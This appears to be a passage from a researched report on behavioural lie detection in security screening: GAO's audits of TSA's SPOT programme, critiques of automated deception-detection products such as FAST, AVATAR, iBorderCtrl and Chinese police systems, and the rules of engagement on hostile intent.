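According to GAO, police in the earlier period arrested 427 people for being in the country illegally, 209 on outstanding warrants, 166 for carrying fraudulent documents and 125 for suspected drugs. The rest included cases of drunkenness, theft and domestic violence. TSA officials linked none of these cases to terrorism and did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist. GAO found the later arrest records too unreliable to break down in the same way, but Skift, a travel news site, reports that 68% of 353 arrests between November 2010 and April 2012 were for immigration offences, drugs or outstanding warrants.

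SPOT cost about $398 million in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. If the 49 airports accounted for three-quarters of that spending, roughly their share of the referrals, each arrest cost around $800,000. TSA argued that SPOT also deterred attackers, which arrest figures can't measure. TSA told GAO that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 SPOT cases to other agencies to check for terrorist connections, but TSA could not document the number and rarely learned what the agencies found.

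SPOT's officers were far more selective than those at the invented airport in the previous section, who flagged one passenger in ten. About 1.3 billion people went through SPOT airports in those two years, roughly two-thirds of them at the 49 airports, so officers there pulled aside about one passenger in 14,000. This kept false alarms down, but it also meant that SPOT would miss almost everyone it was looking for. Even if attackers had been 100 times as likely as other passengers to be pulled aside, officers would have searched fewer than one attacker in 100.

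GAO traced people whom prosecutors later linked to six terrorist plots, and found that at least 16 of them had travelled through airports with SPOT, TSA's behaviour detection programme, on at least 23 occasions. One boarded a plane at Newark in August 2008 to train in Pakistan for an attack on the New York subway. These travellers may have had little to fear at the checkpoint, since they were leaving to join or train with terrorists and may have carried nothing illegal. Some may never have passed a SPOT officer, because TSA did not staff every checkpoint. GAO suggested that TSA study airport video of such people to learn whether they had shown any of the signs SPOT officers looked for.

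### How much officers differed

A test can't be valid if its result depends mainly on who gives it. GAO compared how many passengers each of 2,199 SPOT officers referred for a search per 160 hours of watching, or about four working weeks. Officers averaged 1.6 referrals, with a range of 0 to 26. At least 76 officers were not involved in any referrals over two years. On average, an officer spent the equivalent of one working day in those two years searching and questioning referred passengers.

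The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation in referral rates than any other factor. Age, experience, race, performance scores and other personal characteristics together explained about 3%. TSA said that airports differ in their passengers, their airlines and how readily the local police respond. This is plausible, because officers have little reason to refer people if the police never come. But TSA could not supply data from the same period to test the explanation, and passenger numbers did not fully account for the differences between airports.

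If many officers scored the same video, any differences in their scores would come from the officers rather than the passengers. TSA planned a 2014 study of how consistently its officers read behavioural signs, seven years after it began posting full-time SPOT officers.

### SPOT against random selection

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which TSA is part, completed a study meant to show that SPOT worked. At 43 airports, between December 2009 and October 2010, officers searched and questioned 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by SPOT points. The study counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if police arrested them. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to find such a passenger, depending on the outcome measured. A DHS official told Congress that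 it was nine times more likely.

Random selection was the right comparison because it would show whether choosing passengers by points worked better than searching the same number at random. However, GAO found several faults in how TSA and its contractor ran the study.

Passengers chosen by SPOT and those chosen at random did not have the same chance of arrest. Officers called the police at the same point total for both groups, but SPOT passengers had already scored enough points for a search, while randomly chosen passengers usually started with few or none. The published score sheet's thresholds were four points for a search and six for calling the police, so a SPOT passenger needed two more points and a randomly chosen one up to six. Only the police could check a name for outstanding warrants, so a randomly chosen passenger who was wanted for a crime would probably have been allowed to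 fly.

The reasons for arrest support this criticism. Every randomly chosen passenger who was arrested had fraudulent documents or a prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither, and police held them for reasons such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness or suspected illegal entry. GAO concluded that the study might have considerably overstated SPOT's advantage on arrests. It also noted that the study had found SPOT only slightly better than random selection at detecting fraudulent documents and prohibited items. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum ratio of four, but outsiders can't check because TSA treated the detailed findings as sensitive.

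The officers also knew which passengers had been chosen at random. An officer who believes in SPOT will expect a randomly chosen passenger to be harmless, and may search that passenger's bag less carefully. The contractor trained officers to search everyone the same way but admitted that it could not fully control what they did. One of the study's advisers suggested having some officers choose the passengers and others search them, which would have removed most of the problem.

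TSA began collecting data at 24 airports, found that they were not producing enough random searches, and added 18 more in July 2010. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches. If summer crowds contain more families on holiday and fewer people with false papers, random selection would look less effective than it was.

The contractor had proposed drawing a representative sample from 143 airports, but TSA used those whose local managers agreed to take part, and let the managers choose the times and checkpoints for the random searches. The results therefore can't be extended to all 176 SPOT airports.

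Some officers did not follow the rules for choosing people at random. At one airport they called out numbers that felt random, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports, nine of them in the last two months of the study, too late to correct much. At some airports, officials exempted types of passengers from random selection because they thought it unreasonable to search them. GAO thought that these people were probably lower-risk than average. If so, leaving them out would have made random selection look better and SPOT look worse.

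Even a perfectly run study would have used smugglers, people with false papers and wanted criminals as substitutes for terrorists, a practice the JASON panel had criticised in 2008. In its own plan for measuring performance, TSA stated that it had not yet established the link between these "high-risk" outcomes and real terrorists, and did not expect to measure it precisely.

Even the study's best figure implies that SPOT missed nearly all high-risk passengers. If officers chose one passenger in 14,000, and those they chose were 52 times as likely as a random passenger to be high-risk, they found about one high-risk passenger in 270. If those they chose were only four times as likely, they found about one in 3,500.

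### Signs that point the other way

The other half of the DHS study examined which signs were associated with high-risk outcomes, using records of 247,630 SPOT searches from 2006 to 2010. It reported that 14 of the 41 signs were. GAO repeated the analysis on the full data set and found 18, but it also found 20 signs that were more common among passengers who had *not* turned out to be high-risk. The DHS study had not reported any of those 20.

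This does not prove that 20 of the signs were backwards. The records were poor, partly because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger. They also covered only people whom officers had already pulled aside, which can distort the comparison. For example, if passengers could reach the threshold either by fidgeting and sweating or by handing over a strange-looking passport, then among the people searched, those who fidgeted would carry false papers less often than the others, even if fidgeting had no connection with false papers in the queue as a whole. Only records of ordinary passengers could show whether the signs were backwards. Because of the same selection, the positive results are not good evidence for the signs.

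### The department's reply

GAO recommended in 2013 that DHS limit funding for behaviour detection until TSA had scientific evidence for it. DHS refused, arguing that the study's limitations were too small to overturn its conclusion and that the study's independent advisers had accepted the result. The 12 advisers met for one day, and TSA did not show them the list of signs, the data or the final report. Several said this had hampered them.

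DHS's better argument was that most research on lying concerned low-stakes laboratory lies, whereas SPOT looked for fear and stress in people who might be about to die. DHS said its own studies of such threats supported the method, but security concerns usually kept them out of academic journals. GAO answered that it had read the studies DHS gave it, including a classified review, and that researchers had also studied high-stakes lies. Even so, no experiment has put anyone in a suicide bomber's position, and the validation study can't fill that gap because it included no known attackers.

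DHS also complained that the auditors had ignored what passengers say, although conversation was a large part of the officers' work. But under the procedures, officers held these conversations after they had already used points to select a passenger, and passengers did not have to answer. GAO concluded that the data could not show whether the signs worked, but did not claim that they were useless.

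### Behaviour or looks

If the behavioural signs don't separate dangerous people from others, officers may be selecting passengers on some other basis. GAO describes a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. In the first phase, passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to be sent to airport security for more questions, but the two groups also differed in their physical attributes. In the second phase, the researchers compared selected passengers with others who matched them physically, and the difference disappeared. They concluded that the earlier result "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour. The sample was small, and the researchers measured referrals for questioning, not whether anything was found, but DHS's much larger study did not compare physically matched passengers.

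The arrests in the United States are open to the same doubt. Immigration offences were the largest category between 2004 and 2008. Perhaps people in the country illegally were afraid of uniformed officers and SPOT detected their fear, as its designers intended, or perhaps officers picked people who looked foreign to them.

Several officers said that colleagues were profiling passengers. In 2010 TSA investigators looking into complaints at Newark concluded that one manager had directed some profiling, partly by telling officers to refer people whose passports lacked valid visas or entry stamps. TSA fired the manager. An inquiry in Honolulu in 2011 found no evidence of profiling. In Boston, officers complained in writing in 2012 that others were choosing passengers by race or ethnicity to raise their numbers. The DHS inspector general interviewed 73 officers there and found no sign of racial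 profiling to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

GAO interviewed 25 randomly selected officers, of whom five said that profiling was happening at their airport and 20 said they had not seen it. Seven others contacted GAO to report it. GAO did not substantiate these claims, and the programme's records could not confirm or refute them because the SPOT database had no field for race.

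DHS responded with refresher training and told supervisors not to judge officers by their number of referrals or arrests. In 2019 GAO reported that TSA checked its officers' work with seven checklists, none aimed specifically at profiling. According to the security news site HSToday, TSA told auditors that training and ordinary supervision were enough, but DHS accepted a recommendation to add a specific check for profiling.

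GAO also looked at complaints about all types of TSA screening. Of 2,059 civil-rights complaints that a TSA office reviewed between October 2015 and February 2018, 1,066 showed signs of possible discrimination or unprofessional conduct involving race or other factors. Behaviour detection was only one part of screening, so these complaints can't show how much of the problem it caused.

### Evidence for the shorter list

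After 2013, TSA cut the programme's funding and shortened its list to 36 signs, including the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. TSA gave GAO auditors 178 sources in support of the list, and GAO reviewed and categorised all of them in 2017.

| Sources that TSA cited | Number |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
| Reviews and other publications with no original data | 21 |
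| Original research that did not meet accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound original research that did not apply to the sign in question | 12 |
| Sound original research that did apply | 3 |

The three usable sources supported eight of the signs, and seven of those had only one source each. No valid evidence supported the other 28. Some of these may still be useful, since they may not have been properly studied. But by then TSA had been using behaviour detection for more than a decade, and it had chosen the sources itself.

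### Asking questions instead

The best field experiment on the subject tested a different method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, which the British psychologists Ormerod and Dando (2015) developed for interviewing passengers. A security agent has an informal conversation with a passenger and tests whether his account of himself is true.

*Finding a needle in a haystack* reports a randomised trial in international airports, in which mock passengers with false stories mixed with ordinary travellers. The trial was double-blind, unlike DHS's study, and deceptive passengers were rare, as they are in real life. Agents using an interview method detected 66% of the mock passengers, while agents looking for suspicious signs detected less than 5% (3% according to Live Science's *New Airplane Passenger Screening Method Outshines Old*).

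The gap is very large, but the trial probably put the suspicious-signs method at a greater disadvantage than a real attack would. Mock passengers have no bomb and little to fear, so they may not show the signs those agents were looking for. The interview needs only a false story to work, which is also its main weakness, because an attacker who travels under his own name to visit a real cousin can answer truthfully. Its detection rate also has to be weighed against the number of honest travellers it wrongly flags and the time it takes. Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company, so a trial by people with no commercial interest in the result would be useful.

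TSA had also tried interviews, in a pilot that began in August 2011. Officers questioned every passenger at a checkpoint while still looking for behavioural signs. TSA reported that the officers confused the new signs with the SPOT ones, and that many signs were vague enough to leave room for profiling. It had stopped the pilot by February 2013 but was reconsidering a few months later. GAO does not indicate that TSA tested the interviews on people known to be lying, as researchers did in the British trial.

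### Behaviour detection after 2017

After the 2017 review, TSA still taught in its 2018 lesson plan that fear of discovery produces visible signs. In 2019, GAO reported that screeners could refer passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. HSToday reported that TSA planned to tell screeners to watch for these signs while doing other jobs, such as checking documents. This costs less than a separate force of officers, but a screener comparing a face with a passport has less attention for the rest of the queue.

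A related programme, Quiet Skies, ran until 2025. According to a letter from the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2025), it used behavioural indicators and travel patterns to look for travellers who were not on government watchlists but might be a risk. Federal air marshals then gave these travellers extra scrutiny.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), her reasons were that it cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist, and had become a political tool of the Biden administration. Two cases drove the dispute. The programme had listed Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman and Trump supporter, in 2024. It had also removed the husband of Democratic senator Jeanne Shaheen from the list after she objected.

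Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the charge of political bias a lie. In the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), he said that TSA's systems had picked Gabbard automatically and had worked the same way under both parties. Automatic selection would make a personal vendetta less likely, but it would not explain why the senator's husband came off the list.

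Neither supporters nor critics of Quiet Skies offered a test of whether it could tell dangerous travellers from harmless ones. It never stopped a terrorist, but this is weak evidence against it because attackers are so rare that even a good system might run for years without encountering one. Thompson also had no measurements to support his warning that dismantling such programmes makes the country less safe. In September 2017, GAO reported that TSA had no data on the effectiveness of its behaviour detection or its air marshals, who cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015.

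Noem's decision concerned Quiet Skies, not checkpoint screeners. The 2019 reviews appear to be the latest detailed public account of what those screeners do, so it is unclear how much they still rely on behavioural signs in 2026.

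## Automated screening products and what their makers claim

SPOT's results depended heavily on which officer was watching. A machine would at least apply the same rule to every passenger. DHS started building one in 2008, a year after TSA began posting SPOT officers, and universities and companies have since produced others for borders, police stations and staff vetting. Developers of lie-detecting systems have claimed accuracy of between 60% and 93%, compared with the 54% that people achieve. Where the origin of the developers' figures is known, they come from tests on volunteers, many of whom lied because researchers told them to.

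### Trailers that looked for malintent

DHS called its system Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). It was supposed to detect "malintent", the intention to cause harm, in people walking past a frame of sensors. The sensors measured heart rate, breathing, skin temperature, pupil size, movement and gaze without touching anyone. According to EPIC, a US privacy group that sued DHS for documents, DHS also planned to measure pheromones. DHS put the equipment in trailers that it could take to border crossings or sports events.

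In *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*, Solomon describes a 2008 test in Maryland with 140 paid volunteers. DHS gave some no instruction to have bad intent, told others to have bad intent but carry nothing, and told a third group to smuggle a "disruptive device" past the sensors. Anyone the system flagged faced more intensive questioning. DHS reported 78% accuracy in detecting malintent and 80% in detecting deception.

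The 78% could be the share of all 140 volunteers whom the system judged correctly, or only the share of pretend attackers it caught. If it covers everyone and the three groups were the same size, a machine that flagged everyone would have scored 67%, because two of the groups had bad intent. If it covers only the pretend attackers, it doesn't show how many harmless people the system flagged. Even if FAST was right about 78% of attackers and 78% of everyone else, at the invented airport with 10 attackers among a million passengers it would flag about 220,000 harmless people, and one flag in 28,000 would be correct.

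In March 2011 DHS finished a first round of field tests at a large venue in the north-eastern United States that was not an airport. Two months later, Weinberger reported in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S* that DHS claimed about 70% accuracy in the laboratory and was still analysing the field results. EPIC says DHS refused to make them public.

Ormerod, who later tested an interview method on airline passengers, told Weinberger that having an iris or fingerprint scanned is enough to raise most honest travellers' heart rates. He also doubted that people told to carry out a "disruptive act" behave like terrorists. But he welcomed the attempt to collect data before adopting the technology, which TSA had not done with SPOT. Aftergood objected to the premise because he knew of no evidence that malicious intent produces distinctive physical signs.

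### AVATAR at the Mexican border

AVATAR, the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time, is a kiosk with an animated on-screen face that questions travellers and then assesses their truthfulness. Researchers led by the University of Arizona built it with DHS money. According to San Diego State University's *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future* (2016), it detects changes in the eyes, voice, gestures and posture, and can tell when a traveller curls his toes.

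Claims about AVATAR's accuracy vary widely. The Daily Wildcat, the University of Arizona's student newspaper, reported that in a study by Douglas Derrick, one of the developers, the sensors were right 84% of the time, and 93% with voice added. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* gives the team's claim as 60% to 75%. Different experiments may well produce different figures, but a border agency would want to know which to expect at its own crossing.

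In an experiment by Elkins, Derrick and Gariup, some EU border guards received a "fraudulent" document with incorrect data and tried to pass a checkpoint where the kiosk interviewed them. Elkins, Derrick and Gariup argue that software can detect deception robustly if researchers build the model for the specific context. This is a sensible response to the differences between settings, but a border agency would need a separate model for each kind of crossing, and to build one it would have to know which travellers had lied there.

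AVATAR's best-documented trial took place in Nogales, Arizona, between December 2011 and August 2012, and involved 258 interviews with applicants to SENTRI, a US programme that lets pre-approved travellers cross the Mexican border faster. Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues explain in *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants* that they had little time to prepare and so analysed only the applicants' voices. The kiosk asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant had ever used illegal drugs. It compared the sound of each answer with the speaker's baseline, and a tablet showed officers the unusual answers in warning colours.

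AVATAR flagged 34% of answers in the first round and 39% in the second, or about five per applicant. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers as suspicious. These applicants had already passed checks against criminal, immigration and terrorist databases, and officers rarely rejected anyone at the interview. The personal baseline was meant to make AVATAR flag only very large deviations from a speaker's normal voice, not general nervousness, but a third of all answers can hardly have deviated that much. An honest person's voice may also change more when a machine asks about drugs than when it asks about their address.

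Nunamaker and colleagues did not check whether AVATAR's flags were right, leaving that for later trials, and the kiosk played no part in deciding anyone's application. They found that it flagged US and Mexican citizens at similar rates, and did the same for English and Spanish speakers, and concluded that it showed no cultural bias. Similar rates rule out the crudest kind of bias, but without knowing who was lying, they couldn't tell whether the flags were wrong more often for one group than another.

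The kiosk also had more basic problems. It often registered "yes" as "no" or the reverse, and asked one woman to repeat herself nearly a dozen times. Some officers did not know about the tablet, and one thought that "voice quality" meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer.

Earlier products for detecting lies from the voice had a poor record. *The politics of deceptive borders*, the critique of iBorderCtrl, cites a study in which a commercial voice stress analyser identified only 15% of deceptive subjects. It also reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million on another such product before concluding that it was not useful. These failures are a good reason to test AVATAR properly, though they don't prove that it would fail too, because it used different vocal measures.

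AVATAR then underwent a week of trials at Bucharest airport in December 2013, sponsored by Frontex, the EU border agency, according to University of Arizona (2013). Canada's border agency was testing it in 2016. Privacy International reports that DHS found the system too slow for operational use. This finding does not show whether AVATAR can detect lies.

### The virtual policeman

The EU's iBorderCtrl project, which began in 2016 with about €4.5 million of research funding, had travellers do the interview at home through a website. They uploaded a picture of their passport and answered questions from an animated policeman while a webcam recorded their face. At the border, a guard scanned the traveller's code and saw a truthfulness score out of 100. Hungary, Latvia and Greece took part in the pilot.

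Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University supplied the lie detector, which uses their earlier program, Silent Talker. The software turns each second of video into 38 numbers that describe features such as eye blinks, head movements and redness of the face. A neural network scores each second from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive), and the program averages these scores over each answer. In the original test, an average of 0.05 or more counted as a lie, −0.05 or less as the truth, and anything in between as "unknown".

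O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, accept that no single movement reveals that someone is lying. They argue that a network can learn which combinations of many tiny movements do, without relying on a psychological theory of what lying looks like. This is a reasonable answer to critics of single cues such as averted gaze. But Hartwig and Bond's low figure for how well behaviour predicts lying was already for a combination of cues.

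The researchers tested the system on 32 volunteers, each of whom packed a suitcase. Fifteen used their real identities and packed harmless things. The other 17 learned a false name and a short life story, and an accomplice hid a forbidden item in their perfume box. The item was seeds, soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube standing in for a biological hazard. Everyone then answered 13 questions from a still picture of a border guard, while a researcher in the background chose when to play each question.

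The researchers ran the test nine times, each time training the network on 30 people and testing it on two others, one liar and one truth-teller. On average, it was right 74% of the time for the liars and 76% for the truth-tellers. Individual scores ranged from 10% to 100%, and five of the 18 test subjects had scores of 50% or less. With so few people and such scattered scores, the network's true accuracy on liars might be no better than chance.

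When footage of the same people appeared in both training and testing, accuracy rose to about 97%. O’Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the network had learned something about those individuals, so they report about 75% as the result for people it had not seen in training. They also say they had too little training data and an unbalanced group of participants. *The politics of deceptive borders* adds that the network was probably fitted too closely to its examples, because its 86,586 one-second samples came from so few people.

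The imbalance could explain part of the result. Twelve of the 15 truth-tellers were men, and seven of the ten women were liars. According to *The politics of deceptive borders*, one of the 38 numbers recorded the person's sex. A rule that called every woman a liar and every man honest would have been right about 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%. Nobody has shown that the network relied on sex, but the experiment can't rule it out.

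For *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter for The Intercept took the test before crossing from Serbia to Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system marked four answers false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. One traveller can't establish an error rate, but her result is consistent with the published figures. If the software wrongly marks 24% of honest answers false, an honest person will have about four of 16 answers marked false on average. If the errors are also independent, only about one honest traveller in 90 would have none marked false.

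Former members of the team continued the research. According to Communications of the ACM, Wasiq Khan and his colleagues recorded 100 volunteers, three times the original number, to study which eye and face movements matter. That is still a small sample for software that might one day be used to judge visitors from all over the world.

### Pulse, personality and crime risk

The Chinese products that Zhang saw at the Beijing police expo in June 2026 go further than lie detection. The Tiandy camera can watch six people waiting for interrogation at once, and its screen highlights a raised pulse or blood pressure in yellow or red. The camera's claimed accuracy of over 90% for vital signs is vague. If it means that readings are within 10% of the truth, the camera could give a detainee whose real blood pressure is 130 a reading anywhere from an unremarkable 117 to a high 143. A fast pulse is also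 unsurprising in someone about to be interrogated.

Another firm, Lianxin Technology, claims to infer much more from the face alone. Its brochure says that after a suspect looks at the camera for eight to 12 seconds, the system reports his personality traits, emotional stability, core motivations and risk of committing a crime. Zhang reports that the company says more than 30 Chinese police stations have used the system, and that the brochure recommends it to help police decide whom to detain.

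Lianxin says it trained its language model on 80 million human samples and registered it with China's internet regulator. Registration is not evidence that the model's assessments are accurate. The samples would help only if the company knew what those people were really like and, for crime risk, which of them later broke the law. Even then, the crime data would mainly cover people the police had caught. If the police had watched some groups more closely than others, a network trained on their records would tend to rate faces from those groups as riskier.

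Anhui Wuyu Security Technology records how facial skin reflects light at different wavelengths to detect changes in blood flow that people can't see. Its products use pictures and voices to assess mental health, emotional state, character and integrity. Engineers could check the blood-flow readings against a medical sensor, but they have no sensor to check the integrity assessments against. Zhang reports that the company says it has customers in more than 20 provinces and cities, including border inspection stations. Zhang also reports that employers from the military to kindergartens have used its products to screen job applicants.

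Yang (2023), in *How AI uses micro-vibrations on the face to detect emotions*, describes a trial of a similar method by HTX, a Singapore government technology agency, at the entrance to a public event. A camera recorded tiny movements of the face and neck, and software translated their frequencies into emotions so that security staff could pick out agitated or anxious people. The project's leader called the system "fast, contactless, and accurate", but the article gives no accuracy figure. The day was sweltering, and the heat could also have made people in the queue fidget. HTX hoped to install the system permanently in its users' workplaces.

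### The Pentagon's next polygraph

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the US government, wants $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency's budget request includes "standoff sensing", which takes bodily readings without attaching a device, and software to score them. The agency would use these tools to vet staff and look for insider threats. Congress had not approved the money when the article appeared in late September.

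The Pentagon chose two companies in 2023 to build prototypes. According to Stanciuc, Presage Technologies claims to read a person's pulse and breathing using only ordinary cameras, while Altec Research's device monitors pores, facial skin temperature and head movements. The US Army had worked on the same idea years before with a system called RED-FLAG, which never left development. According to The Intercept (2015), a 2009 patent for the system included a drawing of equipment hidden in another room, monitoring the pores of people who did not know about it.

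In 2008 the JASON panel looked at several remote sensors, including radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and a laser that measures heart rate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' (2021) summary of the report, most were unproven for detecting deception and none was mature. Polygraphs already measure pulse, breathing and sweat quite well by touch, but their weakness in screening is that honest people's bodies react too. Although sensors have improved since 2008, reading the same signals from across a room doesn't solve that problem.

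Polygraphs can be useful even if they don't detect lies, because people who believe they do may confess. The JASON panel made this point about voice stress analysis, which it considered useless. It suggested that a foil-covered cardboard box would be far cheaper and would also encourage people to tell the truth. However, interrogators may also come to believe that such a device detects lies.

How the Pentagon uses the results will matter as much as the sensors. By September 2026, about 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken polygraph tests during a search for people leaking to the press. Asking about one particular leak is closer to the kind of test that the JASON panel thought worked better than chance. But if only one of the 50 was the leaker, and the test correctly judged 80% of both guilty and innocent people, about ten innocent officers would fail along with the leaker.

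How much AI the programme will include is unclear. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that presentation slides showed tools for estimating trustworthiness from text, voices and faces in preparation as of July 2026. When Defense News asked about criticism from scientists and lawyers, DCSA replied that its research did not include large language models, facial action coding, microexpression analysis or voice analysis. It did not mention other models on the slides, which look for "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. It also said it would keep monitoring the excluded technologies.

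### Checking an accuracy claim

The same faults recur in these claims, and most make a product look better than it is. The table lists each fault and what a buyer should ask for.

| Fault | Effect on the claimed accuracy | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Few people tested | A few unusual people can move the average a long way | Hundreds of liars and truth-tellers, and the range of individual results |
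| Liars following instructions | The software learns how people act a part | People with their own reasons to lie, and independent proof of who did |
| Same people in training and testing | The software can recognise individuals | Results for new people, at new places, with different cameras |
| Cut-offs adjusted on the test data | The cut-offs fit the quirks of one group | Cut-offs fixed before the test begins |
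| Unclear cases left out | The hardest people disappear from the score | A count of everyone tested, including unclear results |
| No base rate | A high percentage hides the number of false alarms | Expected false alarms for each real threat at the buyer's site |
| Tests run only by the developer | Mistakes and hopeful choices go unnoticed | A repeat of the test by people with nothing to sell |

Leaving out unclear cases can greatly change the reported accuracy. Suppose a system tests 100 people, calls 30 unclear and is right about 50 of the other 70. Its maker can advertise 71% accuracy, although the system gave the right answer for only half the people. That may be acceptable if unclear travellers go to a human officer, but the maker should then advertise the officers' workload too. O'Shea and colleagues do not report how many of iBorderCtrl's answers were unclear or how they counted them.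 They also set the cut-offs by hand, using data from the suitcase experiment.

Independent replication is probably the hardest evidence to get. Converus sells a lie detector called EyeDetect. The Intercept (2023) quotes a 2020 interview with a member of the company's advisory board, who found the product interesting but did not use it himself. He said the data were still limited and came mostly from one laboratory, and that he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until other people had replicated the results.

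A product could pass every check in the table and still measure the wrong thing, for example by predicting annotators' labels instead of people's feelings, or by detecting smugglers instead of terrorists.

### Who can see the evidence

Outsiders often cannot check these claims because agencies keep the tests secret. EPIC filed three freedom-of-information requests about FAST between 2011 and 2014, and sued in February 2015 after DHS failed to answer the last one. DHS released its final documents that May. Solomon reports EPIC's argument that DHS broke federal law by testing FAST on the public without first assessing the effect on privacy. DHS had made such an assessment in 2008, but for the laboratory tests. The documents released in 2015 included another, dated December 2011, almost nine months after the first field tests ended.

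DHS told Weinberger that it kept the test location secret because people might behave differently if they knew it. This justified hiding the location during the trial, but it doesn't explain why the department kept the results secret afterwards.

Researchers from the Hermes Center, a digital-rights group in Milan, used freedom-of-information laws to request iBorderCtrl's internal documents. They received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out. Travellers usually did not learn their results either. The Intercept's reporter got hers only by requesting her data under European privacy law. A guard may have treated other travellers with more suspicion because of a score that they never saw and could not dispute.

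Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept that he was worried the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. On its website, the project accepted that lie detection would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but argued that discrimination "cannot occur" while the test was voluntary. Consent does not prevent discrimination, because software that misjudges one ethnic group more often than another will also do so among volunteers.

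The Star's *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* (2024) describes a system by Beijing Tongfang Shenhuo United Technology that reads vital signs and more than 20 facial expressions to assess a detainee's mood and warn of illness or suicide risk. A warning that prevents a suicide would be valuable even if many others were false. But the company's brochure promotes the equipment as "covert and unknown to the monitored person". People in some Chinese detention centres may therefore not know that a machine is assessing them, which would leave them unable to tell anyone about a wrong assessment.

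## What rules of engagement and the law of war require

Even if one of these products could detect perfectly that a driver approaching a checkpoint was terrified, a soldier there would still not know whether he could lawfully shoot. That depends partly on the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of treaties and custom that bind every side in an armed conflict. It also depends on his rules of engagement, his own state's orders on when to use force, which may be stricter than the law of war but can't permit anything it forbids.

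### Who a person is and what a person does

Troops may attack a person because of his status (he belongs to the enemy's forces) or his conduct (he is attacking or about to attack). Status alone is enough, so in a war between states a soldier may shoot an enemy in uniform who is asleep far behind the front line. US authorities can also declare an armed group hostile, and troops may then attack its members without waiting for them to do anything threatening.

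A uniform is part of a person's appearance, so judgements of status rely on appearance too. But a uniform is a fairly direct sign of status because armies wear uniforms partly so that others can tell them from civilians, whereas sweat and averted eyes have no such agreed meaning. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes recognising a uniform as an object-recognition task that requires no view of what the wearer intends. Fighters who can't distinguish themselves from civilians must at least carry their weapons openly during an attack and while the enemy can see them preparing for it.

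Soldiers turn to facial expressions and manner mainly when enemy fighters dress like civilians. They must then judge strangers by their actions, and often have to predict those actions.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and positive identification

The main US text is the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005. It defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and property. Both definitions also cover force meant to stop US troops from carrying out their mission. Commanders have a right and a duty to defend their units against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent".

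Hostile intent here means a threat of imminent force, not a feeling or a wish. A boy aiming a rifle at a patrol poses that threat, however frightened or reluctant he looks, while an unarmed man who hates the patrol but keeps walking does not. Because hostile intent must be "demonstrated", soldiers should not act on a hunch about someone who has done nothing.

Under the US rules, an "imminent" use of force "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and soldiers at every level must assess the threat from all the facts they know at the time. Suppose a patrol sees a man digging beside a road at two in the morning, four hours before a convoy is due. He might be a farmer watering his field while it is cool. But an American soldier could reason that he is burying a bomb, and that a bomb meant for the convoy is an imminent use of force. The card that British soldiers carry for self-defence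 lets them fire only at someone who is committing, or about to commit, an act likely to endanger life, when nothing else will prevent it. A British soldier relying on that card would struggle to justify a shot, because he could question the man or stop the convoy, though British troops may also have wider orders for attacking enemy fighters.

NATO's rules describe hostile intent as a likely and identifiable threat. They require the capability and readiness to do harm, as well as evidence, which may come from intelligence, of an intention to attack. Under that definition, neither carrying a rifle nor acting suspiciously is enough on its own. Rules of engagement differ most in how early a soldier may act, and the earlier he acts, the more he depends on prediction.

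A 2009 handbook on rules of engagement from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, lists conduct that may show hostile intent, including aiming a weapon, closing to within weapons range, passing on targeting information and failing to respond to warnings. An observer can check for all of these without inferring emotion. Failing to respond to warnings is the weakest evidence of intent, because a driver with bad brakes or a loud radio may also fail to respond.

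US troops who entered Iraq in 2003 carried a card that required positive identification before they fired. The card defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target", which does not require knowing the target's name. A soldier who sees a muzzle flash in a window and a man with a rifle behind it has positive identification, but seeing only that a man in the street is nervous is not enough.

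### Distinction, doubt and precautions

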